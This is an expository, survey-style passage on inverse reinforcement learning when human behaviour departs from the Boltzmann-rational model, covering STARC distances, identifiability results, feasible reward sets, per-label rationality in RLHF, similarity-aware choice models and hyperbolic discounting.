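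Maximum causal entropy likewise preserves the full ranking only when the observer's sole mistake is the weight on entropy. Even mistaking it for Boltzmann rationality can lead the observer to infer the wrong best policy. In an earlier example, a traveller who follows maximum causal entropy with β = 1 values a junction with ten worthless exits at 2.3, and so goes there 58 per cent of the time instead of taking a sure reward of 2. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality, with noise only at the moment of acting, will wrongly conclude that the junction is the better choice.

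An algorithm that assumes perfect optimality treats the set of actions a person uses as the set of best actions. If the two sets differ at all, the algorithm infers the wrong best policies. Even when people are optimal, their behaviour does not reveal how they rank the policies they never follow.

A systematic bias violates the condition for Boltzmann rationality whenever it changes what the person usually does. The commuter with the false belief about the bridge and Alice with her unwritten paper both violate it. With unlimited data, an algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality is certain to be wrong about which policy is best for them.

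A bias matters here if it changes the person's usual choice, whatever its size. A commuter who greatly overestimates the wait for the bus may still take it most mornings because walking is so much worse. If the two routes are nearly equal, a slight overestimate can change the usual choice. But a guarantee has to hold for every reward function, and any overestimate will lead the commuter to choose the worse route if they like walking to a certain degree. So an observer can rely on the theorem only with some independent reason to think that the person usually chooses well.

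### Measuring the distance between reward functions

The two standards don't distinguish a tiny error from a disastrous one. For that we need a measure of distance between reward functions. The obvious choice is to write each reward function as a list of numbers and measure the distance between the lists, but this works badly. Multiplying a reward function by two doesn't change the preferences it expresses, yet the result can be far from the original. And if the numbers are small enough, the distance between a reward function and its exact opposite is close to zero.

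*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that avoid both problems. The version that Skalse and Abate use first removes the effects of potential shaping and of shifting reward between outcomes, by replacing each reward function with the smallest one that these changes can produce from it. It then scales both results to length 1 and takes half the straight-line distance between them. This distance is 0 for two reward functions that rank all policies the same way and 1 for two that rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are at right angles to each other, which puts them at √2/2, or about 0.71. In an environment with many states and actions, most pairs picked at random are close to that distance.

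For a single choice, removing the shaping means subtracting the average value. The three routes to work had true values of 4, 5 and 1. In the earlier example, an observer explained the daily trips on route A by raising its value from 4 to 10. The STARC distance between that reward function and the true one is 0.40. If the observer had instead swapped the values of A and B, the distance would have been 0.24.

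A machine that switches to a policy the inferred reward function rates at least as highly as its current one may do worse under the true reward function. Skalse and colleagues prove that the loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible policies, is at most a constant times the STARC distance between the two reward functions. They also prove that some such switch loses at least another positive constant times the distance. Any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

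### Small errors with large effects

In their other 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate use the STARC distance to study whether an almost correct planner leads to an almost correct reward function. They prove that when people's policies always differ slightly from what the assumed planner predicts, the inferred reward stays close to the true one only if very different reward functions always lead to noticeably different policies. They then prove that no continuous planner has this property. A planner is continuous if a small change in the reward function causes only a small change in the policy, as with Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy.

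This happens because a very small bias can outweigh the preference of someone who hardly cares which option they get. At β = 1, a commuter for whom the bus is better by 0.01 takes it on 50.25 per cent of mornings, and one for whom it is worse by 0.01 takes it on 49.75 per cent. Their preferences are opposite, at a STARC distance of 1, but their behaviour differs by only half a percentage point. Telling either of them reliably from someone who tosses a coin would take about 160,000 mornings.

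Skalse and Abate show that ruling out very small reward functions by fixing their overall size doesn't help, because potential shaping can make the rewards large while the preference between them stays tiny. For example, rewards of 100.01 for the bus and 100 for walking are large but differ by only 0.01. Knowing that the preference itself is not tiny does help. If one route is better by at least 1, the commuter takes it on at least 73 per cent of mornings, so an error of half a percentage point can't change which route appears better.

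The stakes in this example are also very low, since the commuter loses only 0.01 a morning if an observer gets the preference backwards. STARC counts this as the worst possible error because it measures the loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, which is also 0.01.

A slightly wrong discount rate is more worrying, since it can mislead an observer about people with strong preferences. Suppose a commuter can go straight to the office, which is worth 1, or go through a café, which is worth 0 at both steps. The commuter's discount rate is 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.89. Now consider another reward function, which gives −890 for going to the café, 1,000 for going on to the office, and still 1 for going straight there. At the assumed discount rate, the café route is worth

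−890 + 0.89 × 1,000 = 0,

so this reward function fits the commuter's choices exactly as well as the true one. At the commuter's real discount rate, the café route is worth −890 + 900 = 10, and it beats going straight to the office.

The second reward function comes from the first by potential shaping, with a potential of −1,000 at the café. Shaping that is invisible at a discount rate γ₁ leaves something behind at another rate γ₂:

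γ₁ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂) × Φ(s′).

The part in square brackets is ordinary shaping at γ₂ and doesn't affect the ranking. The last term is a real change in the reward for reaching s′. This change can be large even if the discount rates are almost equal, because Φ can be arbitrarily large. If the observer's discount rate were off by only 0.0001, a potential of −100,000 would have the same effect.

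Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen in every environment where actions affect what comes next. However small the error in the discount rate, the worst-case distance between the inferred reward function and the true one is at least 0.5, compared with 0.40 in the example where the observer raised the value of route A to 10. The theorem applies to any planner whose policy is unchanged by potential shaping, including all three standard ones. They expect the same problem with any planner that uses exponential discounting, and leave open whether it also occurs with hyperbolic discounting. Changing the noise doesn't help either, because a general lemma in their earlier paper implies that if the Q-values are sensitive to the discount rate, so is any policy computed from them.

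Small errors in the discount rate are hard to avoid. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely. Researchers who use IRL often pick a rate somewhat arbitrarily.

A slightly wrong belief about the transitions can cause a similarly large error in the inferred reward. Suppose each step of waiting has a 50 per cent chance of bringing a bus and the observer thinks it is 49 per cent. If a reward function fits the commuter's behaviour, the observer can add 5,100 to the reward when the bus comes and subtract 4,900 when it doesn't, and the new function will fit equally well, because the changes cancel exactly at 49 per cent. At the true 50 per cent, they add 100 to the expected reward of each step of waiting. Skalse and Abate prove that the worst-case distance is again at least 0.5, even if the observer is wrong about only one action in one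 state.

The paper's example is a grid on which every move may slip diagonally. Two reward functions both favour going right when the ground is slippery, but on firm ground one favours right and the other left. An observer who watches someone only on slippery ground can't tell which reward function that person has.

Skalse and Abate prove that when the planner is correct, the standard models leave no harmful ambiguity as long as the machine uses the reward function in the environment where it was learned. Even with a correct planner, there is no such guarantee in a new environment with different transitions or a different discount rate.

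### Whether the worst cases matter

These theorems show that a very wrong reward function can fit the data, not that an algorithm will choose it. No real person has a reward of −890 for entering a café and 1,000 for leaving it, and an algorithm with even a mild preference for small rewards would return the true reward function instead.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, so one bad pair of reward functions is enough to make a planner fail. They suggest applying the same definitions to a smaller set of plausible reward functions. If this set contains the true reward function with 95 per cent probability, and the algorithm returns only members of the set, any guarantee that holds within the set holds overall with at least 95 per cent probability.

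How much this helps depends on the restriction. If every reward in the café example must lie between −10 and 10, the potential at the café must too. An error of 0.01 in the discount rate then shifts the café's value by at most 0.1, too little to overturn a preference of 1. In longer tasks, limiting each reward gives less protection because potentials can build up over many steps. If shaping can change each step's reward by up to 10, potentials can reach 100 at a discount rate of 0.9 and 1,000 at 0.99.

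Some restrictions on the reward function remove the problem entirely. Skalse and Abate point out that if only one transition carries any reward, the discount rate does not affect which policies are best. But the observer has to be right that the person's reward function has this form.

Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion, but they first prove a negative result. When actions vary continuously, as with a steering angle, any dataset is compatible with a person who behaves almost exactly as the assumed planner predicts but whose reward function is very different from the inferred one. The proof adds a very narrow spike to this person's action probabilities around each action in the dataset. The spikes hardly change the person's overall behaviour, but they greatly change how likely the data are. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, since the spikes have to match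 the data.

They then prove a bound that excludes these cases. If θ* stands for the true parameters of the reward function and θ′ for the inferred ones, the bound is

average of ‖θ′ − θ*‖² ≤ (2 / c) × D.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual choices and the choices the assumed planner predicts under the true reward function, averaged over the states the person visits. As the planner predicts the person more accurately, D shrinks, and the largest possible error shrinks in proportion.

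The number c comes from an assumption called *strong log-concavity*, which says that for each action, the logarithm of its probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c. Hong and colleagues give the example that if someone already prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. They give a simple navigation problem where the assumption fails, but report that many natural biases in their experiments satisfied it.

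The bound can be very loose. For a softmax choice between two options at β = 1, the curvature is P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing the first option. The curvature is 0.25 when the options are equally good but only about 1 in 22,000 when one is better by 10. If the observer must allow for differences that large, 2/c is about 44,000.

Hong and colleagues also bound D itself for two kinds of error. For a wrong discount rate, D is at most

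2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error in the rate) / ((1 − γ₁) × (1 − γ₂)).

With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount rates of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound is 3.6. With an error that large, the planner could give a probability of less than 3 per cent to an action the person always takes. The corresponding bound for wrong beliefs about transitions contains 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at a discount rate of 0.9 and 10,000 at 0.99. The errors in the experiments were much smaller than these bounds.

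Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure error by ordinary squared distance, assume that only one reward function fits the data best, and leave it unclear when strong log-concavity holds. These choices also explain why the two groups' theorems don't contradict each other. Potential shaping leaves the assumed planner's predictions unchanged, so the plot of log-probability is flat in that direction, c is 0, and the bound places no limit on the error. The two nearly indifferent commuters have preferences of 0.01 in opposite directions, so the squared distance between their preferences is only 0.0004, which Hong and colleagues would count as a tiny error.

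In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the observer inferred a single number, either the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad, which left no room for reward shaping. Their results are therefore most relevant when the reward function has few adjustable parts. The taxi study, with 22 features, is closer to this case than the Google Maps model, whose 360 million parameters leave far more freedom to fit behaviour with the wrong rewards.

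The milder bound also doesn't protect against a strong bias, because it guarantees a small error only when D is small, and D is large for someone whose bias changes what they usually do. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the bound when its assumptions fail could get a catastrophically wrong reward function without knowing it.

### Keeping every reward function that fits

An observer can avoid choosing a noise model by assuming only a limit on how badly people perform. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, take this approach with data from several imperfect people. For each demonstrator k, the observer states the largest possible shortfall, εₖ, and keeps every reward function r for which

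(best achievable return under r) − (return of demonstrator k under r) ≤ εₖ.

The reward functions that satisfy the stated limits for every demonstrator make up the *feasible reward set*. If those limits are correct, the set contains the true reward function, whether the demonstrators' errors are random or systematic.

The commuter who takes route A because of a false belief about the bridge loses 1 a day. An observer who knows that the shortfall is at most 1 keeps every reward function in which A is within 1 of the best route. These include the true one and many in which A is the best route. If a second commuter takes B and the observer knows that this commuter makes no mistakes, the observer can rule out every reward function that ranks A above B. Another nine commuters with the same false belief as the first would rule out no more, whereas under the noise model each would be further evidence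 that A is better.

Adding a demonstrator can shrink the feasible set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that the set must shrink if the new demonstrator has a small enough shortfall and spends enough time on actions that nobody has yet demonstrated. For example, suppose rewards are scaled to add up to 1 across all state-action pairs. If earlier demonstrators covered 50 pairs and the new one spends 20 per cent of the time on other pairs, a shortfall below 0.2/50 = 0.004 is enough.

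Kim and colleagues also prove two results about how close the feasible set comes to the reward functions that make the truly best policy optimal. It comes close if some mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour is close to the best policy and their stated shortfalls are small. It can also come close when no demonstrator is near the best policy, if every seriously wrong reward function violates at least one demonstrator's limit. By contrast, they construct datasets on which a maximum-entropy method keeps a fixed error even as the guarantee for the feasible set becomes arbitrarily tight. A method that learns from rankings of the demonstrators has the same problem.

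Kim and colleagues' main experiment uses a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that act as shortcuts. In one version, each simulated demonstrator knows about a different portal and consistently ignores the other 19. The researchers evaluated the truly best policy under the inferred reward function and measured how far it fell short of the optimum for that function. With the feasible set, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20, but with the maximum-entropy method it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550.

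They found a similar difference when training a small language model to judge answers to arithmetic problems. Each of five demonstrators could use only one of five calculation tools correctly and made errors with the others. They tested whether the learned scores ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one. The feasible-set method succeeded 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 per cent, worse than guessing, because it fitted the errors that most of the demonstrators made.

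In both experiments the demonstrators had different gaps in their knowledge, so each one's demonstrations could show what others' lacked. If everyone ignored the same portal, the data would contain no example of its use. The true reward function would still be in the feasible set, but nothing would distinguish it from the others there.

The set also always contains a reward function that gives every action the same value, because any behaviour is optimal under it. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward function in the set under which the demonstrators most outperform some baseline policy, such as acting at random. This reintroduces an assumption about people, that they do substantially better than the baseline, but it is weaker than the softmax assumption. The theory also assumes that the discount rate and the transitions are known.

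The observer still needs a way to set the limits on people's shortfalls. A limit set too low can exclude the true reward function, and one set too high leaves the set of possible reward functions too large to be useful. When the shortfalls are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with high limits and gradually lowering them while checking performance on separate data. They leave a more principled method to future work.

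## Repairing the noise: variable rationality, similar options and consistent habits

People are more reliable at some things than at others, yet most noise models use a single β for everything. Letting β vary is the simplest repair, since it leaves the rest of the softmax unchanged. More ambitious repairs change how the model handles similar options, or people who do the same thing every day.

### A separate β for each kind of feedback

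A person can show a robot what they want by steering it (a demonstration), by picking the better of two recorded trajectories (a comparison), or by pressing a stop button partway through a trajectory. Steering is usually harder than picking, so one β is unlikely to suit both. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, measure β separately for each kind of feedback. They ask the person to pursue a known reward function and choose the β that makes the person's feedback most probable. They then use that β to infer an unknown reward function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that an observer cannot identify β without a known reward function to calibrate against.

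In the simulations, an agent crosses a grid of coloured tiles, and the observer must infer how much each of four colours is worth. The observer first sees 20 pieces of feedback on known reward functions, then five on the unknown one. Performance is measured by regret, scaled so that 0 is the best possible under the true reward function and 1 is no better than acting at random. When the simulated people followed the softmax but were very careless, regret was much lower with a fitted β than with β = 1, and about the same as with the true β.

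Setting β too high did more damage than setting it too low. If someone picks an option whose reward is 2 lower than the best one's, the softmax gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−2β) under the true reward function. This limit is 14 per cent at β = 1 but 0.005 per cent at β = 5, so when β is set high, a single slip can almost rule out the true reward function. Setting β too low barely affected regret, but it increased the squared error in the inferred rewards. Erring on the low side therefore works better when a machine will act on the inferred reward function than when the aim is to measure how much a person values each thing.

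Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with three systematic biases from Chan and colleagues' list. Fitting β helped with people who were short-sighted and with people who cared mainly about the most intense moment, but not with optimists. For people who were both short-sighted and focused on the most intense moment, average regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 for an observer who knew the biases exactly. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the difference between the last two could be due to chance, but in many other cases knowing the bias was clearly better than fitting β.

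A calibrated β is useful only if it stays about the same when the person's goal changes. For short-sighted people it did, but for optimists it varied from one reward function to another. With extreme optimism, no reward function made the softmax fit the behaviour well. With extreme short-sightedness, β was stable and the fit was good, but nearly every reward function fitted equally well, so the observer couldn't tell which was true.

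Seven people then did the task. The researchers made steering difficult by running the grid at six steps a second and having the agent keep sliding in its last direction if the person didn't press a key in time. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions shown on screen. The researchers treated each reward function in turn as unknown and fitted β on the other four. This reduced regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people got nearly all right anyway.

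The improvement was especially large when the observer could decide which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). In simulations where people had the same β for every kind of feedback, demonstrations were the most informative at high β and comparisons at low β. A careless demonstrator can produce any of a vast number of trajectories, most of which reveal little, whereas a comparison has only two possible answers and the observer can choose a pair whose answer will be informative.

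Some biases also affect one kind of feedback and not another. Someone who misjudges how far the agent will slide may steer it badly, but can still compare two finished trajectories, because that doesn't require predicting the slide. Asking for comparisons avoids that bias without the need to model it.

The evidence from real people is thin, with only 35 trials from seven volunteers. The volunteers were also pursuing goals the researchers had given them. Assigning goals works in a game or a driving simulator, but nobody can give Alice a known desire to write a paper and then time how long she puts it off.

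### A separate β for each state or person

Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces β with a function β(s), so that the same driver can be reliable on a motorway and erratic at roundabouts. The model multiplies the reward in each state by that state's β before adding up the trajectory:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(Σ β(s) × r(s)).

Since β and the reward appear only as a product, records of one driver can't be used to distinguish a reward of 2 with β = 3 from a reward of 6 with β = 1. Lerner therefore assumes several people who want the same things but differ in where they are reliable. Even then, the reward and β must both be fairly simple functions of the state, because if every state can have its own reward and β, doubling the reward in one state and halving everyone's β there leaves the predictions unchanged.

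This formula can also reverse a ranking. A stretch of road worth 4 with β = 2 counts for more than one worth 5 with β = 1, so the model can represent people who overweight some places as well as people who are careless in them. A softmax over the actions in a single state can't reverse a ranking, because the same β multiplies every action's value. Lerner recovered the right parameters for simulated agents that followed the model exactly, but did not run the planned experiments on human data.

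β could also change over time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a β that rises without limit could describe someone who explores at first and later settles on the best action. With a constant β, the softmax is not a model of learning at all, so they represent learning separately, by letting the person's estimate of the reward approach the truth.

When several people demonstrate the same task, each can have their own β. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, go further and also give each person their own error about the reward. Person i has a coefficient βᵢ and acts on the reward function

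rᵢ = r + εᵢ,

where r is the reward function everyone is supposed to share and εᵢ is that person's consistent deviation from it. The algorithm estimates all of these together. In each update, people with a higher β have more influence on the shared reward function.

Ordinary maximum entropy IRL treats all the demonstrations as the work of one person and matches their average feature totals, so the policy it learns can be no better than the average demonstrator. Beliaev and Pedarsani compared it with their own method in a gridworld with five simulated demonstrators, under 121 combinations of carelessness and error. Their method performed 30.3 per cent better on average, and it helped most when demonstrators acted consistently on wrong rewards. In one case, the demonstrators visited a corner more often than its reward justified, so ordinary IRL inferred that the corner was valuable. The new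 method largely corrected this error.

The simulated deviations were random and centred on zero, so the demonstrators' mistakes tended to cancel. The method would fail on five commuters who all wrongly believed that the same bridge was shut, because it can't distinguish a shared mistake from a shared preference. Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise large personal deviations to stop the algorithm from attributing everything to them. The algorithm would therefore favour the wrong explanation, since including a common mistake in the shared reward function avoids the penalty.

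They prove that the true reward function is one of the best-fitting answers, but not that it is the only one or that their method will find it. Outside the gridworld, they measured how well the learned policies performed but did not check the rewards. In one test, they added recordings of human players to those of an expert program in two Atari games. Their method scored 17 per cent higher than a standard one that treats all the data alike. But the human recordings also differed in colour and frame rate from the simulated games, so the result may have little to do with human error.

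### A separate β for each label

One early alternative to a fixed β for training on people's comparisons was a minimum error rate. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017 that people follow the softmax 90 per cent of the time and choose at random otherwise. The model therefore always gives the worse option at least a 5 per cent chance of being chosen, so no single label can change the odds between two reward functions by a factor of more than 19. This limits the effect of one mistaken label, but the effects of many labels with the same mistake still add up.

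Horter, Markham and colleagues, in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for every label. A language model acts as a judge. It reads the question, the two answers and the person's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The label's coefficient is then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (c − D))),

where c is the threshold at which the label starts to lose weight and k controls how sharply it does so. With c = 0.5 and k = 10, a label with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02.

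The estimate depends on the answer chosen as well as the question. In one experiment, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the feminist bank teller, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Discounting every label on a question that tends to mislead people would waste the especially useful labels from those who get it right.

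Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. Each question had a correct answer and one typical of the bias. The researchers simulated the labels so that the biased answer won more than half the time in most of the tests. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model. Before this training, the language model chose the correct answer 42.4 per cent of the time.

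| Biased labels for each unbiased one | Correct answers with β = 1 | Correct answers with β set for each label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased labels for each unbiased one, other fixed values of β did no better than 1, and neither did random values. The reason can be seen in a single question with three biased labels and one unbiased label. If all four labels have the same β, the best-fitting scores put the biased answer ahead by (log 3) / β, so changing β changes the size of the lead but not which answer leads. When the two answers have equal scores, each label's effect on the fit is proportional to its β, so the correct answer comes out ahead only if the unbiased label's β is more than three times that of each biased one.

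The method depends on the judge being right. For the 21 biases on which the judge identified the more biased answer over 85 per cent of the time, the trained model gave the correct answer more than 80 percentage points more often than with β = 1. For the four biases on which the judge was right less than 55 per cent of the time, the gain was at most one percentage point. The researchers also corrected the judge using 20 labelled examples of each bias, reversing its verdicts on biases where it was usually wrong.

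This method weights votes rather than modelling how people choose. Suppose the correct answer is better by 2, and β is 0.9 for someone who picks it and 0.1 for someone who doesn't. The formula then gives an 86 per cent chance of picking the correct answer and a 45 per cent chance of picking the other one, which add up to more than 100 per cent. The main comparison is with fixed and random values of β, so it doesn't show how much the labels contribute beyond the judge's own verdicts. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model discount what people say they prefer risks paternalism, but they defend the practice for biases that psychologists have long studied.

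### What no β can repair

None of these methods lets β fall below zero, so β still can't reverse a ranking in a softmax choice, and the most an observer can do with a habitual mistake is ignore it. With β near zero, the observer would not conclude that the commuter likes the longer route, but would not learn that the commuter prefers the shorter one either. To learn that, the observer needs other evidence, such as different choices, different people, or a judge that already knows which answer is better.

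Lerner's model and the model by Beliaev and Pedarsani can represent someone who usually picks the worse option, but only because they change the rewards the person acts on. In a choice between two options, a negative β would also represent such a person, and the observer would then treat each mistake as evidence that the person prefers the option they rejected. To use a negative β safely, the observer would have to know which choices were mistakes.

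### Counting similar options once

The softmax can mislead an observer even about someone with no biases, because it counts near-copies as separate options, as it did with the duplicate bus stop. Suppose a walker can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and both paths are equally good. Adding a second path on the right, a few centimetres from the first, lowers the predicted probability of going left from one half to one third.

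Tuning β can't fix this, since all three paths have the same value. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) shows that the problem is inherent in the formula. It proves that if people plan consistently and have at least three actions to choose from, their choice probabilities take the Boltzmann form exactly when they satisfy a monotonicity condition and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which makes the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values. Any repair has to let those odds depend on the other available actions.

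Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, point out that near-copies are the normal case in robotics. An arm can move through space in a continuum of ways, and some regions contain many more similar trajectories than others. Their model, called LESS for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections", divides each trajectory's weight by the number of trajectories like it:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′).

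Here R(ξ) is the reward of trajectory ξ, and the sum runs over all available trajectories ξ′, including ξ. The similarity s is highest when two trajectories have identical features, such as length and distance from an obstacle, and falls towards zero as their features diverge. The bandwidth, which the method sets automatically from a sample of trajectories, determines how quickly s falls.

In the walker's case, suppose the two paths on the right have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0 to the path on the left, and each path has a similarity of 1 to itself. The left path keeps its full weight, while each of the others has its weight divided by 1.9. The probability of going left is then 1 / (1 + 2/1.9), or 49 per cent. If the paths on the right had nothing in common, the formula would reduce to the softmax and the probability would be one third.

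Bobu and colleagues tested this prediction on 80 people recruited online, three of whom failed an attention check. One group chose between a left and a right path around an obstacle, with an obviously bad third path as the check, and 47.5 per cent went left. The other group saw the same paths plus two more on the right. The softmax predicted that 23 per cent of this group would go left, while LESS predicted that the share would stay at 47.5 per cent. Of the 37 people in this group, 15 went left, or 41 per cent.

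The result counts against the softmax (p < 0.05) and is compatible with LESS (p = 0.4), but a sample of 37 people is too small to show that LESS is accurate. A formal test of how closely its predictions matched the choices could not rule out a sizeable error, though the possible error was smaller than for the softmax. People also favoured one of the three paths on the right, which neither model predicted.

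Near-copies of a demonstration change how much an observer inferring rewards learns from it. A reward function that favours the demonstration also favours its near-copies, which take a share of its probability. The observer therefore learns too little from a demonstration with many neighbours and too much from one with few. In one of Bobu and colleagues' simulated examples, two misleading demonstrations passed close to an obstacle and the rest stayed well away. The softmax observer practically ignored those two because they lay in a more crowded region. Its conclusion happened to be right, but it would have been confidently wrong if the misleading demonstrations had been the isolated ones.

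In a larger set of simulations, whichever model the simulated people followed, LESS or the softmax, inferred their rewards better than the other. The case for using LESS therefore depends on the online study and a test in which 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. They had to keep the mug close to the table, away from a laptop or away from themselves. An arm has too many possible movements to sum over, so Bobu and colleagues compared each demonstration with a random sample of movements. They repeated the inference with ten different samples to see how much the answer changed.

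In the laptop task, the inferred rewards varied less with LESS than with softmax for samples of 10, 30 or 100 movements, but not significantly so for 300 or 1,000. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, LESS was less consistent than softmax. They think this is because at least one of the 12 demonstrations usually lies in a sparse region, and the softmax observer infers whatever reward fits that one. This kind of consistency doesn't show that the inferred rewards are correct, and the true reward functions in this test were unknown.

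Using LESS requires knowing which features make options seem similar to a person, and these can include features the person doesn't care about. For example, someone may have no preference between left and right but still think of all the paths on the right as one option. LESS can make a better option less likely than a worse one, which no β can do, but only if the better option has near-copies that share its probability. It therefore doesn't help model a commuter who has a false belief about one of three quite different routes.

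### Building habits into the model

Laidlaw and Dragan let past errors affect predictions by applying the exponential to whole policies. They call the result the *Boltzmann policy distribution*:

P(π) ∝ μ(π) × exp(β × J(π)).

J(π) is the expected return of policy π, and μ(π) is the policy's weight before accounting for its return. Each person follows one fixed policy. The observer doesn't know which one, but can rule some out by watching. The predicted probability of an action is its average probability under all policies, weighted by how likely each policy is given the person's actions so far.

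The weight μ expresses how consistent people are, and a parameter α controls it. When α is small, most of the weight goes to policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. Laidlaw and Dragan used α = 0.2, which predicted real players better than α = 1.

Suppose there are two ways around a pond and one is worse by 1. For simplicity, let β = 1 and let J be the value of a single walk. The softmax gives the worse way a probability of 27 per cent every day, whatever the walker did before. The policy distribution with α = 0.2 gives it 33 per cent at first, 79 per cent after the walker has taken it once, and 95 per cent after four days in a row. The probability rises because the observer has learned that this walker goes the worse way, while the reward function stays the same.

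Computing the distribution is difficult because there are infinitely many policies and each one covers every state. Laidlaw and Dragan approximate it with a neural network that takes the current state and a list of random numbers and returns action probabilities. Each list of numbers corresponds to one policy. Reinforcement learning trains the network to produce policies with high returns. A second network learns to distinguish these policies from ones drawn from μ, and the easier they are to distinguish, the lower the first network's reward. This penalty keeps the policies diverse. Without it, they would all converge on the best one.

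In a small grid where the agent walks around an obstacle to fetch apples, the network needed only two random numbers. After training, one controlled which way the agent went to the tree and the other which way it came back. For the cooking game Overcooked, the network used 1,000. Laidlaw and Dragan then sampled 50,000 policies, simulated a game with each, and trained another network on these games to predict a player's next action from the player's actions so far.

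The policy distribution did nearly as well as imitation learning on the three-minute recordings of real players, where Boltzmann rationality had done no better than guessing. Imitation learning had trained on recordings of other people in the same kitchens, while the policy distribution needed no human data in advance, only the rules of the game and its reward.

The players paused often, which complicates the comparison. A version built from random policies, with no reward information, at first appeared to predict about as well as the full model, mainly because it had learned to predict pauses. With the pauses removed, that version did poorly. Boltzmann rationality improved but still did worse than the policy distribution and imitation learning. The policy distribution predicted the player's exact action slightly less often than imitation learning did.

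Laidlaw and Dragan also used each model to train a robot cook. Robots trained with the policy distribution outscored those trained with Boltzmann rationality in all three kitchens. The partner in this test was a program that imitated human players. Giving the robot a memory of its partner's past actions made little difference, although adapting to habits should be the main advantage of the model. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that policies with memory may just be hard to train.

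The reward was known in all of these experiments, so they test how well the model predicts behaviour, not whether it can recover what someone wants. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known is unlikely to infer the reward from behaviour. They expect their more accurate model to be better at inferring rewards, but leave testing this to future work. Inferring rewards this way would take a lot of computation, because the distribution over policies depends on the reward function and the observer would need a separate distribution for every candidate reward.

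In the pond example, an observer using the policy distribution would give any number of walks along the worse way no more weight than a single softmax choice, as with the commuter who picked a route once and stuck to it. The observer would still lean towards the wrong conclusion but never become certain of it, and evidence from other choices could easily outweigh the habit.

The model doesn't represent why people have their habits. It would treat the commuter's detour around the bridge as one of many ways a person might happen to behave, and would keep predicting the detour even after the commuter learned that the bridge was open.

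## Models that state the bias: time inconsistency, false beliefs and attitudes to risk

A planner that includes the commuter's false belief about the bridge explains the daily detour without assuming that the commuter likes route A. It also predicts that the detour will stop once the commuter learns that the bridge is open. An observer who doesn't know what the commuter believes can infer the belief together with the reward function. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and for time inconsistency, the tendency to make plans and later abandon them.

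### Hyperbolic discounting

Their model of time inconsistency is hyperbolic discounting, the bias that made Alice put off her paper. A reward at a delay of d counts for

1 / (1 + k × d)

of its full value, where k sets how steeply value falls with delay. Suppose k = 1 and the delay is in days. Then $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, the $100 is worth 100/31 = 3.23 and the $110 is worth 110/32 = 3.44, so the person would rather wait the extra day for the larger sum. When the 30th day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100.

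Exponential discounting never produces such a reversal, because an extra day of waiting multiplies a reward's value by the same factor whenever that day falls. It is the only form of discounting with this property. Skalse and Abate (2024) start from this older result in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, and note that people in experiments do reverse their preferences as hyperbolic discounting predicts.

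The discount curve alone doesn't determine what someone will do, because a plan also depends on what they expect of their later selves. Evans and colleagues write the expected utility of an action a in state s, viewed from a distance of d steps, as

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + k × d) + average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1),

where U is the undiscounted utility and the average runs over the next state s′ and the next action a′. The person chooses by the softmax of these values, with d = 0 for a choice they are making now.

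A *naive* and a *sophisticated* person differ only in how they predict their next action, a′. The naive person sets the delay to d + 1, as if their later self will weigh everything the way they do today. The sophisticated person sets it to 0, the delay their later self will actually use when choosing.

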